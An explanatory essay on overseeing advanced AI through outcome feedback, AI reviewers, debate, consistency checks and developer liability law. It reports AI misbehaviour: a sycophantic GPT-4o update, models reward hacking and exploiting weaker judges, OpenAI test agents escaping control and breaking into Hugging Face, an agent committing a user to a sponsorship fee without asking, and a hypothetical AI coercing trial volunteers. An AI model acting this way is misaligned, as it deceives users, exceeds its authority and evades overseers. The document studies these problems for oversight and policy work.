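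The user must also be able to recognise a bad outcome. In one failure from the shopping study, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 as the only suitable model, although it had information about another for $770. The customer got the right racks and had no way of knowing they had overpaid by $180. The researchers also tried revealing the details of every option, which would expose this mistake, but people rarely get that much information in real life.

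Real users can miss much more serious problems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined user feedback on conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Users who leave feedback may be unusual, and an AI classified the conversations, but the result suggests that a later rating won't help if the user still doesn't know what went wrong.

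Liang and colleagues prove that ratings get closer to the ideal as evaluators see further ahead. If each year counts γ times as much as the year before, an evaluator who sees N years ahead can miss up to γ^(N+1) of the possible difference in value between two pieces of advice. With γ = 0.95, that limit is 86% for an evaluator who sees two years ahead and 34% for one who sees 20 years ahead. So when outcomes are distant, the simulation has to cover many years, but the proof assumes that it shows the evaluator what would really happen.

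Long simulations are often unreliable even when short ones work well. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) removed 30% of the connections in neural networks that predict how a four-legged robot moves. The networks kept 90% of their predictive skill one step (a fiftieth of a second) ahead, but only 39% two seconds ahead. *EnvSimBench* (2026) found a different weakness in language models, which predicted the result of an action almost perfectly when it changed nothing but failed badly when it changed several things at once. A national policy on class sizes would affect hiring, school buildings and teachers' pay all at once.

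Hindsight simulation is therefore a poor way to train an adviser on such policies. The world model would have to predict decades of changes without a reliable list of effects, and the adviser could learn to exploit the model's errors. Real results would come too late and too rarely to train on. An evaluator who knows the outcome may also blame good advice for a bad result caused by luck, as human reviewers do. A handful of policies is too few for luck to average out, as it largely does over 10,000 purchases.

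Some research, like shopping, gives quick feedback, because an experiment can show within days whether a prediction was right. But deciding whether a new AI system is safe to release is hard to supervise, and simulation doesn't make it easier. Simulating what the system would do after release would require a world model that already included accurate information about whether the system was dangerous.

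### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

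The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests the company required before release measured sycophancy.

OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday, early use had made the problem clear, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, quoted in *30th April 2025* (Willison, 2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

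This after-the-fact check took less than a week. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, which meant many people could notice the flattery quickly, and the company could replace the model for everyone. Pleasant but bad advice about pensions would have been much harder to notice. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

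### Waiting for the real outcome

A developer can also ask real users for a second rating later. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that requested one when a user opened an email related to an earlier chatbot conversation. Users rated 71 conversations twice, 44 hours apart on average. Their trust rating changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One user confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and one of them pointed out that it no longer existed. But the study had only eight participants, and a related email doesn't prove that someone had acted on the advice.

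Asking people which answer they expect to help more in the long run would be faster than waiting for outcomes. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) tested this with a model trained to give better advice. Raters were about equally likely to prefer it or the original at first sight, but the new model had a 56.3% chance of ranking higher on expected long-term help. This suggests that the wording of the question affects which model raters prefer. But their answers are still predictions, and the study didn't measure whether the advice helped anyone.

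Forecasting lets developers train models on real outcomes without asking users. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate the probability of real events from information available beforehand, then rewarded it according to what happened. They used scoring rules that give a model the best average score when it reports its actual estimate. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has one of 0.30. Training improved the model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains on questions about events that haven't happened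 yet, giving the reward when the results arrive.

Training AI on outcomes works well for forecasting because the events are public and the forecast usually doesn't affect them. Advice is harder to judge this way because a government that follows a recommendation sees the result of that choice but not of the one it rejected. A good forecaster could still help evaluate advice, but the developer would have to show that it is also accurate about what a policy would change.

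Even a reliable final result doesn't show which step of a long task produced it. *LOGIGEN* notes that a common training method gives every step of a successful attempt the same credit, including mistakes that the agent later corrected. It instead penalises each step that moves a database further from the correct final state, which is possible only because the developer knows that state. When only the result is known, *RELACE* (2026) adds it to the information the model had at each step, then measures how much this changes the probability the model gives to the action it took. This method may still credit the wrong step if the model misidentifies what caused the result.

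Rewarding distant results can also encourage new kinds of manipulation. If a developer rewarded a shopping chatbot for customers' satisfaction a month later, the chatbot might learn to discourage customers from comparing prices elsewhere. *MONA* (2025) therefore proposes training a model only on the immediate reward for each step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The model then has no reason to learn a long scheme that the overseer doesn't understand. It could still mislead the overseer about a single step, which *MONA* treats as an easier problem. For advice on class sizes, however, the developer would first need an overseer who can tell in advance whether the advice is good.

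## Replacing the missing expert: AI reviewers and consistency checks

A malpractice case needs a witness about as skilled as the doctor being sued, and an audit inspection needs someone who could have done the audit. If an AI's work is beyond every human expert, no such person exists, and the obvious replacement is another AI.

AI can probably review a lot of human work well. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (October 2026) reported that its system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. A reviewer this good should notice many missed diagnoses, although judging whether a colleague's care was reasonable is a different task. But the system might not be able to review an equally good AI, because both may go wrong on the same cases.

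An AI judge can also misjudge a newer kind of model. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used AI judges to estimate how capable other models were from their answers to old tests. Comparing two models' answers side by side worked fairly well even when one model was much stronger than any the researchers had for reference. But judges older than the first reasoning models underestimated how good those models were at maths.

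### Critique and debate

Recognising an error is often easier than finding it. In critique, a second model looks for faults in the first model's answer, and a judge who may be weaker than both decides whether the objections are sound. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Courts do something similar when lay jurors choose between the two sides' experts. Both methods depend on a false claim being harder to defend than a true one against a capable opponent.

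Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 100 questions about little-known technologies, each with one true and one false answer. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in three short turns each. The human judges were not experts, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single AI adviser, who argued for the false answer in half the sessions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

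Debate therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs. Judging by the percentages, though, there were about 92 judges, too few to be confident that 57.6% accuracy is better than the 50% expected from guessing. When several judges took a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, which is more encouraging.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. Panels of AI judges did no better. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

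*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested the use of a critic with five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge, on programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. In three pairs, adding a critic made the judge approve wrong answers 7–10 percentage points less often than when it had input only from the model that produced the answer. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Letting the two sides reply to each other added nothing measurable, so a single independent critique may be enough. But five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the study didn't include work whose correctness is hard to verify.

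Developers can also use debate in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model solves a problem, another criticises the solution, the first replies, and a judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe this work as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. They also cite an experiment in which training against a weaker judge improved the debaters' mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

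Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate could settle whether a new AI system is safe. A debate can narrow a disagreement to one step that the judge can check, which suits a deductive argument. But a safety assessment combines many uncertain results, and each result could hold up in its own debate without the judge noticing that they all rely on the same assumption.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

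Suppose three AI reviewers check a safety assessment, and each misses 20% of the faults. If they err independently, only 0.8% of the faults (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three. If they always miss the same faults, 20% get through, and the second and third reviewers catch nothing that the first missed.

| How the reviewers err | Faults all three miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Independently | 8 |
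| With a correlation of 0.56 | 116 |
| Always together | 200 |

The middle row assumes that the reviewers respond identically to 56% of the faults and independently to the rest. That correlation comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, even though they came from three competing companies.

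Weaker models shared fewer errors with these judges but also made more errors of their own. On one dataset, the majority vote of a panel of six leading and five weaker models was correct 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three leading models. On the other, the larger panel was correct 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

The problem may grow as AI improves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 130 models, adjusting for the overlap expected by chance at each level of accuracy. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. One possible reason is that progress removes the errors specific to each model faster than the errors all models share. *Three Ceilings* (2026) assumes this in its economic model of expert services.

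Goel and colleagues also had nine AI judges mark other models' answers without an answer key. A Qwen judge passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). Every judge favoured models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. This makes sense, because a judge that would give a wrong answer itself will also accept it from another model. The study measured similarity with multiple-choice questions and couldn't show that similarity caused the favouritism, but Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that shared errors remain a problem in much newer models.

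Agreement between AI judges is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas they would have been wrong on about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates that the nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges.

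Human experts from one profession share errors too. Three surgeons reviewing a radical mastectomy when the operation was standard would probably all have approved it. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to four to six independent judges, so people may still be more varied than models. But the study treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so the estimate leaves out any mistake that most of them made.

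The damage from shared errors depends on how people use the reviewers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. On about 14% of the questions, then, at least one model was right but the majority vote was wrong. If each model instead raises objections, one good objection is enough to expose an error. This is a strong argument for using AI reviewers as critics rather than voters, but only where someone can check their objections.

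### When an AI reviewer knows the outcome

AI reviewers may also fault a good decision because it turned out badly by chance. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 models on 256 simulated office tasks. In each task, an agent could use either of two tools, and a long record showed that one was clearly more reliable. In some runs, the agent chose the better tool and it failed by chance. A model then wrote a lesson from that run. Given the lesson and the full record, a new session of the same model picked the worse tool for the next run 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it received an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

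Some of these choices were defensible, because a recent failure can mean that a tool has broken. The effect was much smaller, but still present, when the record stated that failures were independent. It also varied between models, and the five from Anthropic and OpenAI showed little or no effect. Telling the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand reduced the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%.

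That experiment tested lessons rather than verdicts on someone's conduct. Nakayashiki cites a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues that is closer to a malpractice case. In it, knowing the outcome affected language models' judgments of legal responsibility much more than people's.

It should be easier to hide an outcome from an AI than from a human expert, as long as the model didn't learn it in training, because an organiser can start a new session without the outcome as often as needed. The organiser should also remove earlier reviewers' scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that such scores can influence AI judges. Neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect in the one combination of model and task where the researchers tried them.

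### Catching contradictions

People can sometimes show that an AI is wrong without knowing the right answer or being better than the AI at the task. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed asking a model related questions whose answers must be consistent. They found that a chess engine gave opposing assessments of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse, which is impossible. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his record.

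Suppose an AI gives smaller school classes a 60% chance of raising pupils' later earnings by at least 3%, and a 50% chance of raising them by at least 1%. Any rise of at least 3% is also a rise of at least 1%, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. At least one of the forecasts is wrong, and we can tell without waiting 20 years to measure the pupils' earnings.

Bets can measure how serious such a contradiction is. If the AI traded at its own probabilities, it would buy a ticket for $60 that pays $100 if earnings rise by at least 3%, and sell a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if they rise by at least 1%. Someone who took the other side of both trades would gain at least $10 whatever happened. If the forecasts were 60% and 59%, the guaranteed gain would be only $1.

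Consistency checks also work for cases that involve no probabilities. Caplan and colleagues in effect ran one on anaesthetists. They changed only whether the injury in a case was permanent, and the anaesthetists' ratings of the care changed. The researchers could detect this inconsistency without knowing whether the care had really been appropriate. A human reviewer may remember the first version of a case, so researchers usually have to give the second version to someone else, but they can give hundreds of versions to separate sessions of the same AI model.

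However, consistent answers can still be wrong. If the AI gave a 90% chance that smaller classes raise earnings by at least 1% and an 80% chance that they raise them by at least 3%, the forecasts would be consistent even if smaller classes had no effect. An AI that relied on one badly flawed study could answer hundreds of related questions without contradicting itself, because every answer would contain the same mistake. A contradiction also doesn't reveal which answer is wrong. If a developer trained the model to avoid contradictions, the model might correct the wrong answer or change the right one to match it.

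### Planting faults to test the reviewer

An organiser can also measure how good a reviewer is by hiding known faults in the work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave them to 11 AI systems. The best found 71, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. If the systems had missed errors independently, about one error in 6,500 would have escaped all 11, rather than 7 in 100.

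All seven missed errors were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that it reported every measure the researchers had taken. Without that statement, a careful reviewer should ask whether the researchers had left out inconvenient results, but none of the systems did.

Finding more errors also creates more work. The 11 systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, though many of the comments presumably overlapped. Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms, so it isn't clear how much checking someone would have to do to find the 93 correct ones.

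Detection rates depend heavily on the kind of fault. The faults in Litvak's first set were so easy to spot that the models found nearly all of them. In *FLAWS* (2025), which used 713 errors that undermined a paper's main claims, GPT-5 included the right passage among its ten best guesses 39.1% of the time. The best system in *ProReviewer* (2026) mentioned the planted error in only 27% of 115 papers. These studies used different models and scoring methods, so the figures mostly show that a reviewer has no single detection rate for all kinds of error.

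This matters when someone uses planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. If a reviewer finds 71% of the planted faults and 142 real ones, the estimated total is about 142 / 0.71, or 200 real faults, with 58 undiscovered. But if the real faults are harder to find and the reviewer catches only 30% of them, the total is about 473 and 331 remain. Litvak suggests estimating the detection rate separately for each type of error, but notes that this fails for types that no system catches.

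Realistic faults are especially hard to plant in work that is beyond human experts, because someone has to think of the fault first. Bowkis and colleagues describe a mistake few human researchers would make, in which an AI researcher names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Now that this mistake is known, an organiser can plant it and see which reviewers notice. An AI could invent other faults for the test, but it may have the same blind spots as the AI reviewers.

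## Holding AI developers liable

A developer in a hurry to release a model may not look for its faults, or may ignore those that reviewers find. Liability would give the developer a financial reason to find and fix them. A court can sometimes hold a developer liable without understanding the AI's reasoning, because the case may depend on how people built and tested the system, or only on the harm it did. The table shows what a court would have to establish under the main liability rules.

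| Rule | About the developer's work | About the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | A reasonable developer would have taken more care | The missing care caused it |
| Professional malpractice | Competent developers ordinarily do better | The poor work caused it |
| Product liability | The product was defective | The defect caused it |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Nothing | The AI system caused it |
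| Strict liability plus damages for near misses | Nothing | The AI system caused it, and it could have been far worse |

### Whether AI developers have a standard of care

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) asks whether courts should judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by the customary practice of their field. Choi would reserve this treatment for occupations that meet three conditions: the work depends on judgment more than exact science, poor judgment can do serious harm, and society can't do without the service. People need surgery even when surgeons disagree about how to perform it, so the law allows a range of competent methods.

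AI development meets these conditions only in part. It can clearly cause harm, and developers use judgment when they choose a learning algorithm, its settings and the training data. But they often reuse other people's choices, and Choi expects their methods to become more uniform than those of ordinary programmers. Choi also did not consider AI an essential service in 2024. Society would therefore lose little if liability discouraged some of it, so Choi prefers strict liability for now. A reviewer for Jotwell also preferred strict liability in the near term. As people come to depend on AI, Choi thinks courts should require reasonable care where experts agree on the basics and apply the malpractice standard where they don't. Many more people rely on AI today than in 2024, so the period that suits strict liability may be short.

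In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Choi argues that the law should focus more on the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. This could help when no expert can explain why a model gave a particular answer, because a court can still find out which data the team used, which tests it ran and which warnings it ignored. But a careful team can still produce a model that gives bad advice, and the team's records won't show which advice was bad. This approach will also work less well if AI models make more of the choices about design and testing themselves.

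In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes creating the profession that Choi finds missing. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would have to train, prove their competence and follow binding technical and ethical standards. A tribunal of their peers could revoke the licence of anyone who fell short. An engineer could then refuse an employer's order to rush a product on the grounds that it would be malpractice. Choi doubts that a professional standard suits a young field without agreed methods, but Sharma considers that lack the best reason to set up institutions to develop them.

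Sharma's main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced for COVID-19, some in under four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested them and concluded that none was ready for patients, though hospitals were already using some. A tribunal could punish such errors without waiting for a patient to prove an injury. It would have more trouble with questions that the field hasn't settled, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its aims, because the tribunal's members could all make the same mistake.

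The leading developers already publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they would add. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. These documents are only weak evidence of a custom, because they record what a company says it will do rather than what it does, and the company can rewrite them later. And since no developer has seen the catastrophes the frameworks are supposed to prevent, the developers' agreement mostly shows that they share a view of the risk.

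The frameworks could still set a minimum standard. If every leading developer tests whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, a developer that runs no such test will struggle to show that it took reasonable care. The frameworks are less useful for deciding how thorough a developer's test should have been.

California's SB 53 also makes the frameworks legally important, because it requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish one and follow it. A court can check this fairly easily by comparing what a developer did with what it promised. But a company that promised ten tests and ran eight would break the law, even though it ran more tests than a company that complied by promising and running five.

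### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, after removing safeguards that it uses in public versions. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, failed to follow its own policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

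These allegations describe negligence, and a court could assess them without finding out what went on inside the models. But California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so it must show that OpenAI misled people or endangered the public, and doesn't have to calculate a victim's losses. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to change OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from them. The state also seeks civil penalties.

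OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. If other labs test their models in much the same way, OpenAI might be protected under a strict rule that defines reasonable care as following industry custom. Under ordinary negligence, it could follow custom and still lose, as the tugboat owner did in *The T.J. Hooper*.

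California's lawsuit against OpenAI is at an early stage. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta explained the case to readers of his newsletter on November 22. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so the allegations remain untested.

If the suit goes ahead, it could produce much better evidence than is now public. California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but has answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. METR could study only what OpenAI agreed to show it, whereas a judge can order the company to hand over documents and its staff to testify.

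Other plaintiffs have tried different rules. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a state suit that alleges both negligence and strict liability. A private suit, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), also alleges both. A plaintiff who relies on both can still win under one if the court rejects the other. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned expert review, it is uncertain how well existing liability law fits AI. These cases should show some of the places where it doesn't fit.

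### What strict liability leaves to prove

If US courts treated advanced AI as they treat blasting, developers would be liable for the harm it caused however careful they had been, so nobody would have to decide how many safety tests were enough. The "strict" product liability in the Florida and Lines suits is less strict. To find a design defective, US courts often ask whether the developer could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost, and answering that requires an expert who understands the design.

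Causation remains hard to prove under any of these rules. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs to sponsor an event. He couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The user had given a vague instruction, the agent had chosen how to carry it out, and the developer had let it make commitments without asking the user.

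Yao suggests that courts use the agent's log to find where the agent departed from the task the user had authorised. If the log shows that the user approved the sponsorship, he should bear the cost. If the agent committed him without asking, Yao's approach suggests holding the developer strictly liable under product liability law. California's AB 316 already prevents a developer from escaping liability just because the AI acted autonomously.

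A log can't show what would have happened otherwise, and developers also dispute how much they could have foreseen. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Some scholars think a developer should only need to foresee the general way in which AI systems sometimes go wrong. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care, but points out that it doesn't settle how a court should divide the blame between developer and user.

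### Charging developers for near misses

Even a perfect strict liability rule fails if the harm is too large for the developer to pay for, or if no court survives to hear the case. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes to solve this by making developers strictly liable and adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of a catastrophe they could never pay for. In one of his examples, an AI running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them become ill. They can sue, but the same fault in a more capable system with larger aims might have killed far more people.

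Suppose a developer releases an agent that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe worth $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer has only $20 billion, so it can expect to pay at most $2 million and can ignore the other $998 million of expected harm.

Now suppose the same fault is likely to cause ten smaller accidents. In one, the agent breaks into a hospital's computers and starts copying itself to other networks, but staff disconnect it in time. The hospital loses $5 million. To make the developer account for the whole risk, the court would add about $100 million, a tenth of the missing $998 million, to the hospital's $5 million.

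A safety measure that costs $200 million and halves both kinds of risk would prevent $525 million of expected harm. Under ordinary damages, it would save the developer only $26 million, so the developer would have no financial reason to adopt it. Adding the punitive damages would raise the developer's saving to the full $525 million.

The award depends on two numbers that nobody can measure well. The table shows how much a court would have to add in each case.

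| Chance of catastrophe | Ten smaller accidents expected | One expected | 1% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $100 million | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $10 billion | $1 trillion |

Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of catastrophe, which would change the award by the same factor. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release would face the same uncertainty, but without any evidence from the accident. Jurors would have that evidence, but knowing about the accident might also lead them to exaggerate the danger.

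The right-hand column covers dangerous systems that give little warning. If the chance of a smaller accident happening first is only 1%, the award needed for a 1 in 10,000 risk is five times what the developer owns, so the judgment-proof problem returns. The proposal therefore works best for faults that show up often and does little about a system that behaves well until it can do enormous damage.

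There may be more warnings than people would have expected a few years ago. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that developers were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. Its examples include unauthorised access to an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Such incidents could reveal a lot about the risk, but many do too little damage for anyone to claim compensation. The nonprofits are asking only for a court order.

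The threat of punitive damages could also lead developers to hide the warnings. Suppose a $100 million filter prevents half of the smaller accidents but leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. It prevents $25 million of harm and saves the developer $524 million. Weil therefore wants the largest awards when preventing the accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely. This principle is right, but to apply it a court would need to understand the fault well enough to identify those cases.

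Existing US law is a further obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The hospital's award would be 20 times the compensation. But the Court had upheld an award more than 500 times the actual damages in *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much greater harm. Weil's proposal could rely on that reasoning, though a statute would be a safer basis.

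### Insurance and innovation

Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance, so that a company with few assets couldn't take risks with other people's safety. A $100 billion policy on top of the developer's own $20 billion would raise the expected payment for the catastrophe only from $2 million to $12 million, still far below $1 billion. The policy would mainly be useful for paying large awards after near misses. But California, where many developers are based, doesn't let insurers cover punitive damages, so lawmakers would have to change that too.

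Insurers would then have a reason to examine models before release and charge more for dangerous ones. But insurers have centuries of data on fires and none on AI catastrophes, so they might have to rely on the developer's own tests.

Strict liability could also block useful products. Suppose a model would earn its developer $500 million, give its users another $2 billion in benefits they don't pay for, and cause $1 billion in expected harm. Society would gain $1.5 billion from its release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $500 million and wouldn't release it. A subsidy could correct this if the government could estimate the benefits. The current rules can cause the opposite mistake, because a developer that expects to pay for almost none of the harm would release the model even if it benefited nobody else.

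*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) objects more broadly to new laws for new technologies. Legislators can't predict how a technology will develop, so their rules may lock in early designs, discourage experiments and help large companies that can afford to comply. Dickinson would leave most problems to general law, including the law of negligence, which judges can adapt case by case. This is a reasonable argument against compulsory insurance, which would be much harder for a start-up to afford than for Google. It is less convincing for catastrophes, because judges adapt the law after the harm is done and may have only one case to learn from.

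### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has changed its general product liability law instead of writing a separate liability law for AI. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products put on the market from December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless.

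A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. A court therefore still needs a standard for judging the product, though not the developer's conduct. If a program reads X-rays, the court might have to decide how many tumours people are entitled to expect it to find.

The directive helps claimants who can't examine how the product works. Suppose such a program misses a woman's tumour. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, while protecting trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the program was defective.

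Even with these documents, she may find it excessively difficult to prove her case because the program is so complex. The court must then presume a defect, causation or both, if she shows that what it presumes is likely. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. This shifts much of the risk of uncertainty from the patient to the company, which has better access to the evidence. But she still needs some evidence that the program probably failed, which may be hard to find when the work is beyond human experts.

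The directive also keeps a defence under which a developer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence becomes more plausible the harder a model is to understand. Member states can remove it for some products, so whether a developer can use it may depend on the country.

Claimants must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to sue normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification, which can include a software update, starts a new period. Even 25 years would be too short for many asbestos victims and barely long enough for Mindy Hymowitz, whose cancer appeared 25 years after her mother took DES.

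The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover money lost through bad advice alone. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive. For some claims that the first directive doesn't cover, it would have made it easier to prove that a developer's fault had led to an AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. An investor who loses money on an AI's advice therefore still depends on national law, which usually requires proof of fault.

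### Incident reports and inspections

Both liability and safety research depend on someone learning of an incident. SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would have to qualify on other grounds, for instance because the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a higher risk of catastrophe. California would have learned more under a rule that covered near misses, though hospitals' experience suggests that developers would interpret any vague definition in their own favour.

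The EU also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Neither system works if a developer doesn't notice what its agents have done, and OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim.

Independent inspectors could look for such failures without waiting for a report. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits of developers of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. In a stronger version, modeled on PCAOB inspections, inspectors could pick past safety tests themselves, read the original logs and check whether the results support what the developer published. They wouldn't need to know whether the model was safe, but they would need a standard for how much evidence is enough to release it. No such standard exists yet for advanced AI, though the PCAOB has one for audits.
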